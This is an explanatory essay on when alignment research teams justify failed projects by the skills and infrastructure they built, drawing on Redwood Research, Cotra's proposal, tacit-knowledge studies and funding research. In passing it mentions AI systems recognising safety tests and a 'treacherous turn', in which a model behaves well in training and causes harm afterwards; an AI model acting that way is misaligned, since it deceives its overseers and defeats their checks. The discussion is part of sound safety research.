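# Justifying alignment projects afterwards by the skills and infrastructure they built

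## What is a capacity-building justification, and when is it post hoc?

Research teams sometimes miss the result they aimed for and then say that the work was worthwhile for what it taught them. Such a defence is a capacity-building justification. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation in Berkeley, gave one in September 2022 in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. Its researchers had wanted a system that never wrote about anyone getting injured. They fell well short, but credited the project with "value as a learning experience". This kind of justification is sometimes a fair account of what a project was worth, but people also supply it because the original reason no longer holds.

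Alignment research is the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) traces the worry behind it to Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people should be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. What people "intend" is open to dispute, since a system could follow their instructions, their preferences or their values, and these can differ. Much current work uses a narrower working definition, "ensuring that AI behaves as intended" (*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, 2025), because scientists still largely don't know what coherent goals or values, if any, today's systems have. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Casper and Mindermann (2026) say the urgent problems include AI systems that can recognise a safety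 test and developers' increasing use of AI to oversee AI.

Many alignment researchers worry most about systems more capable than any that exist when they start work, so they study smaller models or milder failures than the ones they fear. A project can therefore be useful because of its result or because it leaves people better equipped to work on the real problem when it arises.

A project's *technical goal* is the research result its team said it was trying to reach, such as a classifier that never fails. *Capacity* is what the project leaves behind that makes later research easier: skills, code, data, trained people, working relationships, and tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people can't fully write down. A *capacity rationale* is the claim that a project is or was worth doing because of the capacity it builds. People make this claim in proposals and retrospectives. A *proposal*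 is any document from before the results that explains why the project is worth doing, such as a grant application or an announcement post. A *retrospective* is a document in which people assess their own project after the results.

### Why capacity is a serious reason

Some research skill comes only from doing the work, or from time spent with people who have done it. The classic evidence is *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), which followed the spread of a new type of gas laser from the Canadian defence laboratory that first built it. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed their members. He later interviewed at five North American laboratories. The laser was neither large nor very expensive, and someone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days. Yet nobody he spoke to had managed to build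 one from written sources alone, although several had tried and the literature was considerable. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned an experienced laboratory, or had taken on someone from one. Of the twelve transfers of knowledge that Collins mapped, four involved people moving for a long period.

The missing knowledge could be a very small detail. In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins recalled builders who worked from a circuit diagram and naturally stood the heavy capacitor on the bench. This made the lead to the top electrode too long, so its inductance was too high and the laser would not work. Anyone who had visited a working laboratory would have copied the metal frame that raised the capacitor close to the electrode. Written instructions could also specify more precision than the laser needed. One laboratory could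 not machine its electrodes precisely enough, while an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail with complete success.

Such gaps can last for years. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2000) reported that Western laboratories had only just repeated twenty-year-old Russian measurements of sapphire's quality factor (roughly, how long a crystal rings). He attributed the delay partly to missing tacit knowledge.

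Software is easier to copy than a laser, so the physics cases probably overstate the problem for alignment research that consists mostly of code. They fit better where a project depends on handling people, such as teaching paid labellers to judge a model's answers. Collins's laboratories picked up the knack of getting a laser to work from laboratories that had already done so. A team that missed its technical goal may have learned to run a labelling operation, and it may know several approaches that don't work, but it can't pass on a skill it never acquired. Its claim to have learned a lot is therefore more believable about the parts of the project that worked.

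Tools and teams are a simpler case. A dataset, a labelling interface or a team that has learned to work together can serve a second project even if the first project's question was a dead end.

Who benefits also matters. Capacity is *private* when it benefits the researcher or organisation that did the work, and *shared* when others in the field can use it. Published code is shared as soon as it appears. Tacit knowledge starts out private, and Collins's evidence suggests that publishing a paper does little to spread it; people have to talk to each other or change jobs. When staff at Redwood Research answered questions on a public forum in October 2021, they counted as part of the organisation's value both the capacity to do better research later and the capacity that other organisations would gain by hiring its employees away.

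### Cotra's case, made in advance

Capacity rationales can also come before any disappointment. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) gave one for a whole genre of research that had barely begun. She worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy but was not writing on its behalf. She proposed taking existing models that seemed to have more knowledge than some group of people about a task with no simple score, and finding out how to get the best performance from them. Her example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released the year before. Its training had given it a lot of information about symptoms and remedies, but when asked for health advice it tended to imitate a random internet user.

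Cotra named three ways in which such work could reduce the long-term risk from AI. The first was "practical know-how and infrastructure". She expected any lasting approach to alignment to rely on human feedback, and expected a lot to depend on details such as who judges the model's answers, how much practice they get, what questions researchers ask them, how to combine conflicting judgments, and whether there is software that makes it easy to collect good feedback. The second was that better-behaved models would be better assistants in the years before far more powerful systems arrive. The third was the chance of discovering or verifying a long-term solution.

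Cotra thought that most of the know-how would be developed eventually anyway, and that the benefit was having it sooner and in better shape, which matters most if powerful AI arrives soon. Some people concluded from the same premise that nearly all the value must lie in verifying long-term solutions. Cotra replied that all three benefits (know-how, better assistants and verification) were likely to come one way or another, and that extra work could speed up or improve any of them. In a footnote, she estimated that verification accounted for a third to three quarters of the value, which leaves a quarter to two thirds for know-how and better assistants together.

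The justification depends mainly on how much earlier the capacity arrives because of the project, and estimates of that are rough. In a related case, Cotra thought it reasonably likely that if Paul Christiano had not led a 2020 OpenAI project on summarising text with human feedback, nobody would have produced a paper of similar scale and quality for another year or so.

One of Cotra's replies to objections resembles the defences that teams offer in retrospectives. The objection was that practice on today's models would not help against a "treacherous turn", in which a model behaves well during training and causes harm afterwards. Cotra conceded that she was very uncertain about this, but added that even if the work failed there, the know-how and the better assistants would still matter. She had therefore offered capacity as a fallback justification in writing before the projects had any results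 to defend.

The work could also help the careers and influence of people who worry about catastrophic risk from AI. She called this a real consideration that could tip a close decision, but said she wouldn't support the work for that reason alone. She also thought experience was less valuable when the alignment community had less access to it.

### When people gave the reason, and whether it is true

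Cotra wrote in advance, but she could still be wrong about capacity. Arguments about failed projects often confuse when a reason was given with whether it is true. Suppose a team spends two years on a training method that does not work, and builds a platform for collecting human judgments along the way. Any of four things might have happened.

| | The reason is true | The reason is false |
|---|---|---|
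| **The team gave it before the results** | It promised a platform that other groups needed, and three of them now run experiments on it. | It promised the same platform, and nobody has used it since the project ended. |
| **The team gave it after the results** | It had never mentioned a platform, but now points to one, and three other groups do rely on it. | It had never mentioned a platform, but now points to one that nobody uses. |

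A capacity rationale claims that the capacity a project built made the project worth doing. This table counts that claim as "true" only if the capacity exists, the project created it or brought it forward, and it was worth more than what the same people could otherwise have done with the two years. Showing that the team learned something is not enough, because that is nearly always correct and so is no use to a funder. The platform's three groups of users show that it exists and is useful, but if someone else was a month away from releasing an equally good one, the rationale is still mostly false.

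The bottom row of the table holds *post hoc justifications*, which are reasons that people first give, or first give real weight, after they know the results. The term refers only to timing and is not an accusation. A *rationalization* is a post hoc justification that comes from the wish to defend a choice, without new evidence about the choice's value. A *reassessment* is a change of view that new evidence supports, and some post hoc justifications are good reasons of this kind.

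Calling a reason a rationalization is a claim about how it arose, so a true reason can still be one. Suppose the team wanted to defend its two years, looked for anything that had gone well, and found the platform. If the platform had flopped, the team would have pointed to its dataset, or else to its junior staff. The three groups of users are real, and the reason may even pass the demanding test above, but the team found it by looking for a defence. A false reason, meanwhile, need not be a rationalization, because the team may have been honestly mistaken about who was using what.

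A defender who shows that the platform has users has not answered the charge of rationalization, and the project may still have been worthwhile even if nobody mentioned the platform until the method failed. Someone deciding whether to pay for the platform's upkeep needs to know only whether it is useful. For a funder considering the same team's next proposal, it matters a good deal when the team first gave this justification, because that affects how far to trust the team's account of its own work.

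### Three degrees of advance statement

Even the timing is less clear-cut than the table suggests, because people's commitment to a reason they put in a proposal can vary widely.

The weakest evidence that capacity-building was an original reason for a project is a passing mention of it at the start. *Redwood Research's current project*, the 2021 post announcing the organisation's classifier project, set a technical goal that could fail: a classifier good enough that nobody could find prompts with a noticeable chance of getting an injurious text past it. Other benefits appeared in one sentence about "more mundane reasons", such as the project's suitability as the organisation's first public one of its type. A mention like this shows that someone had thought of a benefit, but not that it influenced the decision. If a retrospective later rests the whole case for the project on that benefit,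 the justification is still post hoc, because the benefit was not given that importance at the start.

Giving a reason weight means saying how much of the case depends on it, as Cotra did with her rough fractions. A reader can compare those fractions with a later account, and would have grounds for suspicion if know-how went from a minority of the expected value to all of it after the technical work stalled.

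The strongest commitment a project can make is to name a measure that could show its justification had failed. Cotra gave a good one for the technical side, in a design she called sandwiching. Researchers first train a model with feedback from experts, such as a coding model with feedback from software engineers. They then try to reach the same performance with the help of people who can't code. If the second model is worse than the first, the method has fallen short by a measurable amount. Cotra gave no comparable measure for capacity, so no result would show that the know-how had failed to build up.

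When a team adds capacity-building as a second way for a technical project to succeed, the project fails only if both the technical goal and the capacity-building fail. If nobody has said what failed capacity-building would look like, no outcome counts as failure. Redwood's staff came close to saying this in the 2021 forum session, when someone asked them to imagine that it was 2027 and the organisation had failed to be useful. They listed ways the research might have gone wrong, then added that the questioner would also have to imagine the capacity-building not working out, but they did not say how anyone would tell whether it had.

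Shared capacity is fairly easy to write a measure for. A team could state in its proposal that within a year of the project's end at least two outside groups will have run experiments on its platform, or that another organisation will have repeated its labelling procedure without help. Private capacity is harder to verify. A team could record how long its first round of data collection took and predict how long the next will take, but outsiders would mostly have to rely on the team's own report for both numbers.

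## How do careers, publication and access to compute shape the choice of project?

The people who report on a project's private capacity are usually the people who gained it. A researcher who spends two years on a failed project keeps what she learned, and she may have known at the start that she would. It therefore helps to know what researchers can gain from a project apart from its technical goal. In alignment research, they may gain a better next job, publications, and access to *compute*, the processing power needed to train and run AI models.

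### Careers

Researchers keep their skills and papers when they change jobs. If a team tries to build a classifier that never fails and doesn't succeed, the funder has no classifier, but the engineers have learned how to train language models. They therefore lose much less from the failure than the funder does. This favours projects that teach skills employers already want, which often means hands-on engineering with the kinds of models companies use. If such a project fails, the team can still say that it trained people.

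The value of the skills to a researcher depends on where she can work next. In 2023 a group of anonymous critics of Redwood Research estimated that a junior or mid-level research engineer there would earn $150,000 to $250,000 a year, compared with $40,000 to $50,000 for an academic researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area and $200,000 to $500,000 for a comparable researcher at a company. The critics later explained that the academic figure is for PhD students, so it exaggerates the gap for anyone more senior. They also wrote that Redwood paid two to three times as much as academic labs, but their ranges imply three to six times.

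On these numbers, a PhD student who moves to a company multiplies her pay by at least four. Her student project accounts for only part of that increase, but even a small part could be worth more to her than anything else the project produced. Practical experience seems to count for a lot in hiring. In the discussion that followed the critique, one researcher said he would respect four years at a top AI lab notably more than a new PhD, and someone who had interviewed many candidates for machine-learning engineering jobs completely agreed. These two opinions are weak evidence that employers reward engineering on current models.

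Sometimes the whole purpose of a project is to train people. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt discuss an intensive three-week machine learning bootcamp that Redwood ran in Berkeley for about forty people around the end of 2021. Shlegeris helped to lead Redwood, and Greenblatt wrote and taught some of the material. Shlegeris estimates that about 70 per cent of the motivation was to help people who already wanted to work on AI safety get jobs and do them better, and the rest was to interest people who otherwise wouldn't have done such work. He thinks that many of the participants, perhaps most, now work on AI safety, though he accepts that a lot of them would have done so anyway.

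Other organisations benefited too. In 2023 a member of ARC Evals, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, wrote that its biggest source of hires was people who had trained at, applied to or worked for Redwood. They accounted for three employees and two people on work trials. She said she was socially close to Redwood, but the number is small and specific enough for someone else to check.

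If a team justifies a failed research project by the people it trained, a funder can reasonably ask how many more people the same money could have trained through a bootcamp. But a bootcamp would probably pass on less tacit knowledge, so it isn't obvious which would have been the better use of the money.

Organisations face career incentives too, because they compete to hire the same people. Shlegeris recalls that around the time of Redwood's paper on its injury classifier, he and his colleagues felt pressure to "project strength and project competence". Anthropic, then a new AI company, was competing for some of the same hires, and Redwood wanted to be the obvious place for safety researchers to go. Shlegeris believed at the time that Anthropic was pitching itself dishonestly and felt he had to compete with it on this. He now regrets that as foolish and thinks Redwood should have held to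 very high standards of accuracy and attracted the people who care about that. The first version of the paper made the results sound better than they were, and Redwood later published a correction.

This is one person's recollection, several years later, and part of it concerns a competitor. He also says he wasn't much involved in releasing the paper. His account of his own side is fairly believable because it doesn't flatter him. If he is right, the pressure to recruit affected how Redwood described a finished project. It might also affect the choice of project, since an organisation that needs to impress recruits has a reason to pick work that will look impressive. If the work then disappoints, the organisation can still appeal to recruits by telling them they will learn a lot there.

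### The cost of changing topic

Researchers also tend to choose projects that suit the skills they already have. In late 2021 Redwood began work on interpretability, the attempt to understand how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour. Shlegeris says the field looked promising, and that he wanted to work on it in particular because he thought he was good at mathematics and inventing concepts. He now thinks those skills were far from the most relevant, and that giving them so much weight was the worst part of the decision.

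There is quantitative evidence of this tendency among biomedical scientists. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated how much money it takes to change what scientists work on, using data from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States. Scientists often propose their own topics to the NIH, but the agency also holds competitions for money set aside for narrow topics it chooses, such as brain tumours in children. Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, explained the method for general readers. Each competition he studied offered roughly $2 million to $3 million. He measured how similar each scientist's earlier publications were to the competition's topic and looked at who entered. From this he inferred how much money would make up for a given change of direction.

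Scientists would have to expect an award of about $4 million to apply for a project that differed by 30 per cent from their earlier work, which is a common size of change. That is much more than the NIH awards through any of its common types of grant. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) charts who applied and shows that similarity to past work mattered far more than money. Being in the top one per cent for similarity affected applications roughly 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile.

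Myers also compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning a grant differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. Any later difference between them would therefore mostly be due to the grant. The winners published more than the losers, and their work was closer to what the NIH had asked for. Both effects faded after four to five years.

These results partly support a team that defends a failed project by the capacity it built. If it is so expensive to get scientists to change topic, a team that has already moved into alignment research would be costly for a funder to recreate. However, the fading effect suggests that paying people to work on a subject for a few years doesn't reliably keep them there. The argument that a project brought five new people into the field is stronger if they are still in it several years later.

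The $4 million is also only what would persuade a scientist to move, and the move could be worth much more or much less to everyone else. Myers found that targeted grants attract scientists who are more productive, which may more than offset the grants' extra cost. Established biologists have specialised for many years, so a young software engineer can probably change topic more easily.

### Job security

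Researchers may be more willing to try something new if a failure won't end their funding. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) tested this by comparing two ways of funding academic biology in the United States. A typical NIH grant lasts three to five years, pays for a project with defined deliverables, and is hard to renew after a failure. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private non-profit, appoints scientists, typically for five years, and lets them change projects. The first review is lenient, and scientists whom HHMI drops get two more years of funding while they look for other support.

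The researchers followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995. HHMI doesn't choose people at random, so the researchers needed a comparison group of similarly accomplished scientists. They started with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, who still had to raise most of their money elsewhere, especially from the NIH. They then gave more weight to the winners who most resembled the HHMI group on the criteria HHMI uses for appointments.

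By the preferred estimates of Azoulay and his colleagues, an HHMI appointment raised a scientist's total publications by 39 per cent and the number in the top one per cent for citations by 96 per cent. But the HHMI scientists also published 35 per cent more articles that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work. Their topics changed more and were newer. These results are what one would expect if they were taking bigger risks. Azoulay told MIT News that the researcher "has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished".

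Job security may explain only some of the difference, because HHMI also gave its scientists more money and better feedback, and it may have spotted promise that the statistics could not capture. A post on the blog Nintil suggests the effect may be too large to be true, and points out that HHMI funds a narrow elite. Azoulay has said it isn't clear how well the model would scale.

If the result is roughly right, it suggests that scientists who must show deliverables to keep their laboratories open will be most tempted to justify a failed project by the skills and infrastructure it built. Scientists can report a failure plainly if their funder expects some. This is a guess, because Azoulay and colleagues measured publications and topics and didn't look at how scientists explained their failures.

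In a sense, funders who choose people are buying capacity from the start. Redwood's first grant from Open Philanthropy, in 2021, was for $10 million, and critics complained that the organisation had little track record at the time beyond its founders' reputations. The grant was riskier than an HHMI appointment, which goes to someone who has already run a successful laboratory. But if a funder makes a grant mainly to build up a team, the grantee can reasonably point to the team as a result. That may still be a poor justification if the team was too expensive or didn't last.

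Funding rules also affect what an outsider can learn from a proposal. NIH reviewers like to see preliminary results, so many applicants propose research that is already well advanced. Their proposals can match their final papers closely because they knew much of the answer when they applied. Other scientists propose one thing and do another. In 1980 Mario Capecchi of the University of Utah asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two and advised him to drop the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put nearly all his effort into the third anyway, had strong evidence within four years that it could work, and later shared a Nobel prize for the resulting techniques. By his own account, he would have lost his NIH funding if the project had failed. Azoulay and colleagues, who tell the story, suspect that it is unusual, but it shows that a mismatch between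 a plan and the work that followed can come from good judgment.

### Publication

Reviewers find finished, measured results easiest to judge. In machine learning this means results on models that already exist, so a researcher who worries about future models has to find a smaller question that she can answer now. This favours projects with a clear score. Even if the score is disappointing, the team can still justify the project by pointing to a published method, dataset or code that others can use in later work.

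A project can satisfy reviewers and still miss its technical goal. Redwood's injury-classifier paper got into NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. An academic who advised Redwood on follow-up work recalled that Redwood had cared mainly about one ambitious feature of the project, that an attacker could try any text at all. He thought Redwood had somewhat arbitrarily included the other unusual feature, the use of human judgment to decide what counted as an injury. His impression was that the reviewers liked this second feature more. This is one person's memory of one set of reviews, but in this case acceptance was weak evidence that the team had got what it wanted.

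Publication can also contribute to the *streetlight effect*, the tendency to study what is easy to study even when the answer may lie elsewhere. Greenblatt thinks that interpretability researchers do this by picking behaviours that are easy to explain and by dividing models up in ways that bring out the parts that are easy to understand. A researcher may then correctly show that a mechanism contributes to a behaviour without checking how much of the behaviour it accounts for. Many other small mechanisms may matter more in total.

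Greenblatt tried to avoid this in his own work at Redwood. He chose a task that language models need to do very often, deciding whether the next word should be "is" or "was", and tried to explain all of it in small models with two to four layers. He broke each prediction down into the contributions of single words, then the adjustments from combinations of two words, three words and so on, and read an enormous number of examples. He found a mess of overlapping rules of thumb, such as attending a bit more to capitalized words, with corrections on top of them. He saw no obvious way to reproduce the model's choices except to train another model.

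Most of this work was never published. Shlegeris thinks it left Greenblatt with a deeper understanding of language models than most interpretability researchers have. Greenblatt is less sure. He says he did a lot of things that were "kind of dumb", and warns that his results may not carry over fully to bigger models. So there may have been good reasons for not publishing. But if only tidy explanations get published, people who rely on the papers will think models are easier to understand than they are. Both men say this happened to them. When their team measured how much of a model's behaviour existing explanations captured, the scores were much worse than the literature had led them to expect.

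A failure like this could have been useful shared capacity, because other researchers would have learned from it what they were likely to find. But most of it stayed inside Redwood, so mainly Redwood's staff learned from it.

### Should Redwood have published more?

The critics argued in 2023 that Redwood should publish much more. They understood that Redwood had never written up a significant fraction of its research. Much of the rest was available only on the Alignment Forum, which machine-learning researchers outside the safety community seldom read, and conferences had accepted only two of Redwood's papers. In the critics' experience, writing up a project takes perhaps 10 to 20 per cent of its total time, and the write-up is useful even internally, for bringing new people into the project. Publication would let outsiders find mistakes and build on the work. It would also let funders who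 didn't personally know Redwood's staff judge what Redwood was achieving.

The critics also described what they believed were Redwood's reasons for publishing little. Redwood did much of its research to decide what to do next, and saw little point in polishing preliminary results that would soon change. Some of its leaders worried that weak papers could do more harm than good. Redwood also hoped to influence AI companies through personal contact with their researchers. The critics saw some merit in the first two reasons, but thought a candid limitations section would address much of the worry about quality.

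Redwood's chief executive replied that he also wanted more research output, and he blamed the shortfall partly on poor organisation and management. But he disagreed with the critics about which work was best. Redwood thought its most significant output was causal scrubbing, a method for testing explanations of a model's behaviour, which it had published only as forum posts. The critics were more impressed by an interpretability paper that a conference had accepted. The academic adviser objected more broadly that the critics' way of judging output would make any ambitious research programme look bad, especially early on.

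The adviser is right that a count of conference papers would undervalue a young organisation with difficult aims. The critics have the stronger argument about capacity, though. An organisation that doesn't publish may have built a lot of capacity, but it can't expect outsiders to give it much credit for this. The critics acknowledged that a large body of good unpublished research would make Redwood better value for money than they could see. Some reviewers of their critique had seen unpublished work and thought it generally weaker than the published work, but readers couldn't check that either.

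Shlegeris now agrees with part of the critics' view. He wishes Redwood had published something sooner on the injury classifier, with a lower bar for success. Better still, Redwood could have started with a one-month project with a tangible output, assuming that its first paper of this kind would be bad. A project that short would also have been easier to justify by the skills and infrastructure it built, because whatever the team learned from a failure would have taken only a month.

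Avoiding ambitious projects also carries a risk. Greenblatt wonders whether Redwood has overcorrected and now does too little ambitious research, and he thinks the safety community makes too few different ambitious bets. The HHMI results give some support to this view, since the scientists with more freedom to fail had more great successes as well as more failures. Short projects are a good way to learn how to do research, but a researcher who only ever does short projects is limited to questions she can answer in a month.

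### Compute

Access to compute limits which experiments a researcher can run. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined how far this had pushed universities out of work on large models. From 650 notable machine-learning models, it selected those in the top quarter for compute compared with others of their time. Academic labs produced about 65 per cent of these large models in the early 2010s, but only about 10 per cent in the early 2020s. By 2022, teams made up entirely of industry researchers produced about 81 per cent. The study also checked the hardware in 2,333 papers from the 2021 NeurIPS conference, and found that teams with industry members reported hardware about five times as powerful as that of other teams.

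Universities also differ from one another. In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) studied 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences and found that large technology firms and the top 50 universities increased their presence at the main AI conferences after deep learning took off in 2012. They argue that unequal access to compute widened the gap between large firms and less elite universities.

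Access to compute only partly explains the divide between academic and industry research. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that academics have more varied interests than companies do, and that many of their questions don't need much computing power. They found that academic-only teams wrote a smaller share of the papers in fields where abstracts mentioned compute more often. Some academics may have lacked enough chips to work in those fields, while others may have preferred a different subject. The data stop in 2022, so they show how the divide opened but not how wide it is now.

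Academics turned to models that companies had trained and released. Google released a language model called BERT in 2018, and between 2019 and 2021 the number of NeurIPS papers that studied BERT or its close relatives more than tripled, to 65, or about 3 per cent of the conference's papers. A company that releases a model can therefore influence what other people study, and may intend to. Besiroglu and colleagues give the example of the OPT language models, whose developers hoped that outside researchers would help make such models more robust and less biased, and note that a company can also save money on recruitment and training if people outside it already use its tools. Someone who defends an academic project by saying that students learned to work with a company's model may be describing a benefit to that company as much as to alignment research.

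Access to a company's compute lets safety teams justify projects by a different kind of capacity. Large training runs depend on custom software and on engineers who can deal with hardware failures as they happen. Few people outside the big companies can learn to manage such runs. A safety team that has used a company's largest models can truthfully say that it gained experience it couldn't have got elsewhere. That experience stays private unless the company lets the team share it or team members leave. Work on a small released model provides less exclusive experience, but other researchers can repeat the work and reuse the code.

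A shortage of compute can also turn a research project into a software project. Greenblatt's method of breaking down predictions soon required very large calculations, because the number of combinations grows so quickly. He and his colleagues wrote a lot of code to make the calculations efficient enough to run. Shlegeris now says that they kept working on these problems when they could have given up and done something easier. Greenblatt thinks the approach was probably wrong. A team in this position can easily justify its project by the software it built, but that software is useful only if someone wants to do those calculations again.

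Public computing programmes could ease some of these limits, but they would also influence which topics researchers choose. Besiroglu and colleagues mention national schemes in the United States and Britain, and recommend that such schemes favour research that companies are likely to neglect, including interpretability and safety. That seems sensible, but it would give every researcher who is short of compute a reason to describe her work as safety research. Myers's results suggest that many would propose something close to their existing work. Credits or special access from a company might have a similar effect, and a researcher who wants to keep the access may also avoid topics that would embarrass the company.

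### What an incentive can and can't explain

A project shaped by careers, publication and access to compute can still be a good choice. A researcher may pick interpretability because it suits her talents, will get her a job and runs on the chips she has, and it may also be the most useful thing she could do. Talent is a good reason to choose a topic, and funders deliberately use money and compute to draw people towards neglected work. The fact that researchers benefited from a project doesn't show that they could have done something better.

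Incentives matter more when someone has to decide how far to believe a capacity rationale. If a team's members would gain skills and better job prospects however the research turned out, they had a reason to choose the project even if they expected it to benefit nobody else. Their choice is then poor evidence that the project was valuable to others, and so is their later report that they learned a lot. This is least troubling when much of the capacity is shared. Redwood's bootcamp helped the careers of the people who attended, but ARC Evals could say whether any of them were worth hiring. The problem is greatest when a project produces a lot of private capacity and almost no shared capacity, as with a large body of unpublished code that only its authors know how to use. The code may have been worth building, but nobody else is in a position to judge.

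## How can capacity replace a technical goal after a project fails?

The team in the earlier example had a training method that failed after two years, but it built a platform along the way. A few years later everyone, including the team, may remember this as the platform project. This can happen without anyone lying. Funders, possible recruits or the team's own members want an explanation for the failure, so the team looks for something good that came out of the work and finds the platform. It gives the platform more weight than before, and eventually remembers it as one of the original aims.

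### Setting the goal and missing it

It is easier to justify a failed project by the capacity it built if the proposal was vague about capacity. A team can guard against this by writing down at the start whether it would do the project for the capacity alone. Many teams would probably say no, since there are cheaper ways to train people, and would then find it awkward to claim later that the training justified the project.

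Research projects are rarely clear failures. A method might improve a model's answers to easy questions but not to hard ones. The team can then report that it missed its goal, lower the standard, or talk about something else, such as the skills and infrastructure it built. An honest team would first answer its original question in writing, comparing the result it hoped for with the result it got, and only then discuss other benefits.

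The team might also ask for another year, arguing that its platform and trained staff would otherwise go to waste. *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976) tested whether people keep spending on a failing project because they chose it themselves. In the experiment, 240 business students played managers. Some chose one of two projects to receive an entire research budget, learned how it had turned out, and then divided a second budget between the two. They gave their first choice 64.8 per cent of the new money if it had done badly and 46.0 per cent if it had done well. The effect was weaker among students who had not made the first choice themselves.

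This finding has replicated poorly. Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993), in *Escalation Bias*, used Staw's own case materials but changed the decision to one about advertising or product design. They ran seven comparisons with 365 students. In five, students with bad results reinvested less than those with good results, and the two groups' averages across all seven were about 54 and 55 per cent. The paper also cites an earlier attempt to repeat the central part of Staw's study, in which 96 people who got bad news reinvested 46 per cent.

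Later results are also mixed. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (2021) also had 365 participants, and found that they put more money into the more promising projects. FORRT's replication catalogue entry, *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, lists that study as a failed replication, along with one mixed result from 2022. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which was preregistered, reports partial support for Staw. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, found that people reacted differently to bad news when they had made the investment themselves and when the news came with a financial loss. Personal responsibility may therefore matter in some conditions, but these results don't show that people generally put more into a project because it is failing.

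Even Staw's original result doesn't show that the students decided badly, because, as Armstrong and colleagues point out, they had too little information to know which project deserved the money. Research often takes years to pay off, so one bad result may be a weak reason to stop. The students were also spending imaginary money, whereas an alignment team has its jobs at stake, which could make the effect stronger. But the team also knows far more about its project, which could make the effect weaker.

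In a working organisation, Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989) found conditional support for having someone other than the person who started a project decide whether to continue it. The support is modest, because Armstrong and colleagues cite the same work as another case where people did not put more into failing projects. Still, an outside decision takes little effort, and a team that should continue ought to be able to persuade someone who didn't choose the project.

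### Explaining the result

Staw measured what people did with money, but a capacity rationale is an explanation people give. Armstrong and colleagues describe a more relevant experiment, in which people who had suffered a loss were more concerned to explain it than people who had succeeded were to explain their success. This fits ordinary experience, since few people would have asked the team what else it had achieved if the training method had worked.

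After a project fails, its funder wants to know where the money went, potential recruits want to know whether they should join, and team members want to feel that they haven't wasted two years. The funder needs a comparison with other uses of the money, while a junior engineer may just need to hear that the failure wasn't her fault. A team that writes one retrospective for everyone will be tempted to give the funder the consoling version too, so it would do better to console its staff in private.

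Making teams explain themselves doesn't always make them more honest. Lerner and Tetlock's *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (1999) reviewed a large body of research on when having to justify oneself to others reduces bias, leaves it unchanged or makes it worse. The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011), a book about improving American intelligence agencies' work, draws on this review and calls accountability "no panacea".

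Timing may partly explain why the effects vary. If a team knows beforehand that a well-informed critic will question its choice of project, it can still choose another. If it first hears the question two years later, it can only concede the mistake or come up with a better defence. This suggests that a funder should ask its hardest questions at the start. But most of the experiments behind this literature concern individual judgments, and a research team's choice of project takes much longer and involves many people.

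The funder's question also affects the answer. Asking "What did we get for our money?" encourages the team to find some benefit to report. A funder could instead ask how the team made its decisions and when it noticed that the method wasn't working. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* reviews experimental work emphasising the benefits of judging people by how they decide, but also notes blind spots in that work. One danger is that a team could follow a careful procedure for years and produce nothing that anyone needs.

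### Looking for a benefit

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) reviewed evidence that people are more likely to reach the conclusions they want to reach, but only if they can construct justifications that seem reasonable. Because the review covered many experiments, no single replication could confirm or refute it, and *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) discusses three questions that are still open in the field.

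Kunda's limit explains a lot about why teams turn to capacity in particular. The team with the failed training method can't say that the method works, because its own tests show otherwise. It could call the failure an important scientific finding, but other researchers can read the paper and disagree. The claim that the team learned a lot faces hardly any such limit, because it is nearly always partly true. It is also hard to show that the team gained too little, since tacit knowledge and good working relationships have no standard unit and the main witnesses are the team's own members.

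Some arithmetic shows how easily a team can find a benefit even if its project did nothing useful. Suppose the team considers six possibilities: new skills, reusable code, a dataset, more capable junior staff, contacts with other groups, and a clearer idea of what doesn't work. Suppose each has a 30 per cent chance of seeming present by luck. The junior staff, for example, might have improved just as much on any other project. Each benefit then has a 70 per cent chance of not appearing, and the chance that none of the six appears is 0.7 multiplied by itself six times, or about 12 per cent. The team has an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one. In general, for *k* possible benefits that each have chance *p* of seeming present by luck:

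chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With three possible benefits, the chance that at least one passes by luck is 66 per cent, and with twelve it is nearly 99 per cent. To bring it down to 5 per cent with six, the team would need to examine each benefit strictly enough that it had less than a 1 per cent chance of passing by luck.

The formula is correct only if the benefits are independent, meaning that seeing one makes the others no more or less likely. They probably aren't, since a cheerful team may be more likely than a gloomy one to see every benefit. Suppose half of all teams are cheerful and have a 50 per cent chance of seeing each benefit, while the other half are gloomy and have a 10 per cent chance. The average chance for each benefit is still 30 per cent, but the chance that a team sees at least one falls from 88 per cent to about 73 per cent. If all six benefits always appeared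 together, it would be 30 per cent. The chance can also be higher than 88 per cent if the benefits tend to replace one another, as when a team that neglects its code has more time for its dataset.

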